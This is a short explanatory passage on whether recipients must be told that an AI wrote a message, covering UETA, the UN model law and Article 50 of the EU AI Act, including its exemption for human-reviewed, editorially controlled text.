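The recipient may not be able to tell from the address that a machine wrote the message. "Anna" at a shop's domain could be an employee or an AI agent. UETA doesn't require senders to disclose that software wrote a message, and Article 9 of the UN model law leaves disclosure to other rules.

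Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which applied from August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. An agent that answers customers by itself would fall under this rule. A draft that the owner reads and sends herself probably wouldn't, because the customer is then dealing with her.

Under the same article, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. It is exempt if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Clicking Post after only glancing at the text would be a poor basis for claiming that exemption.
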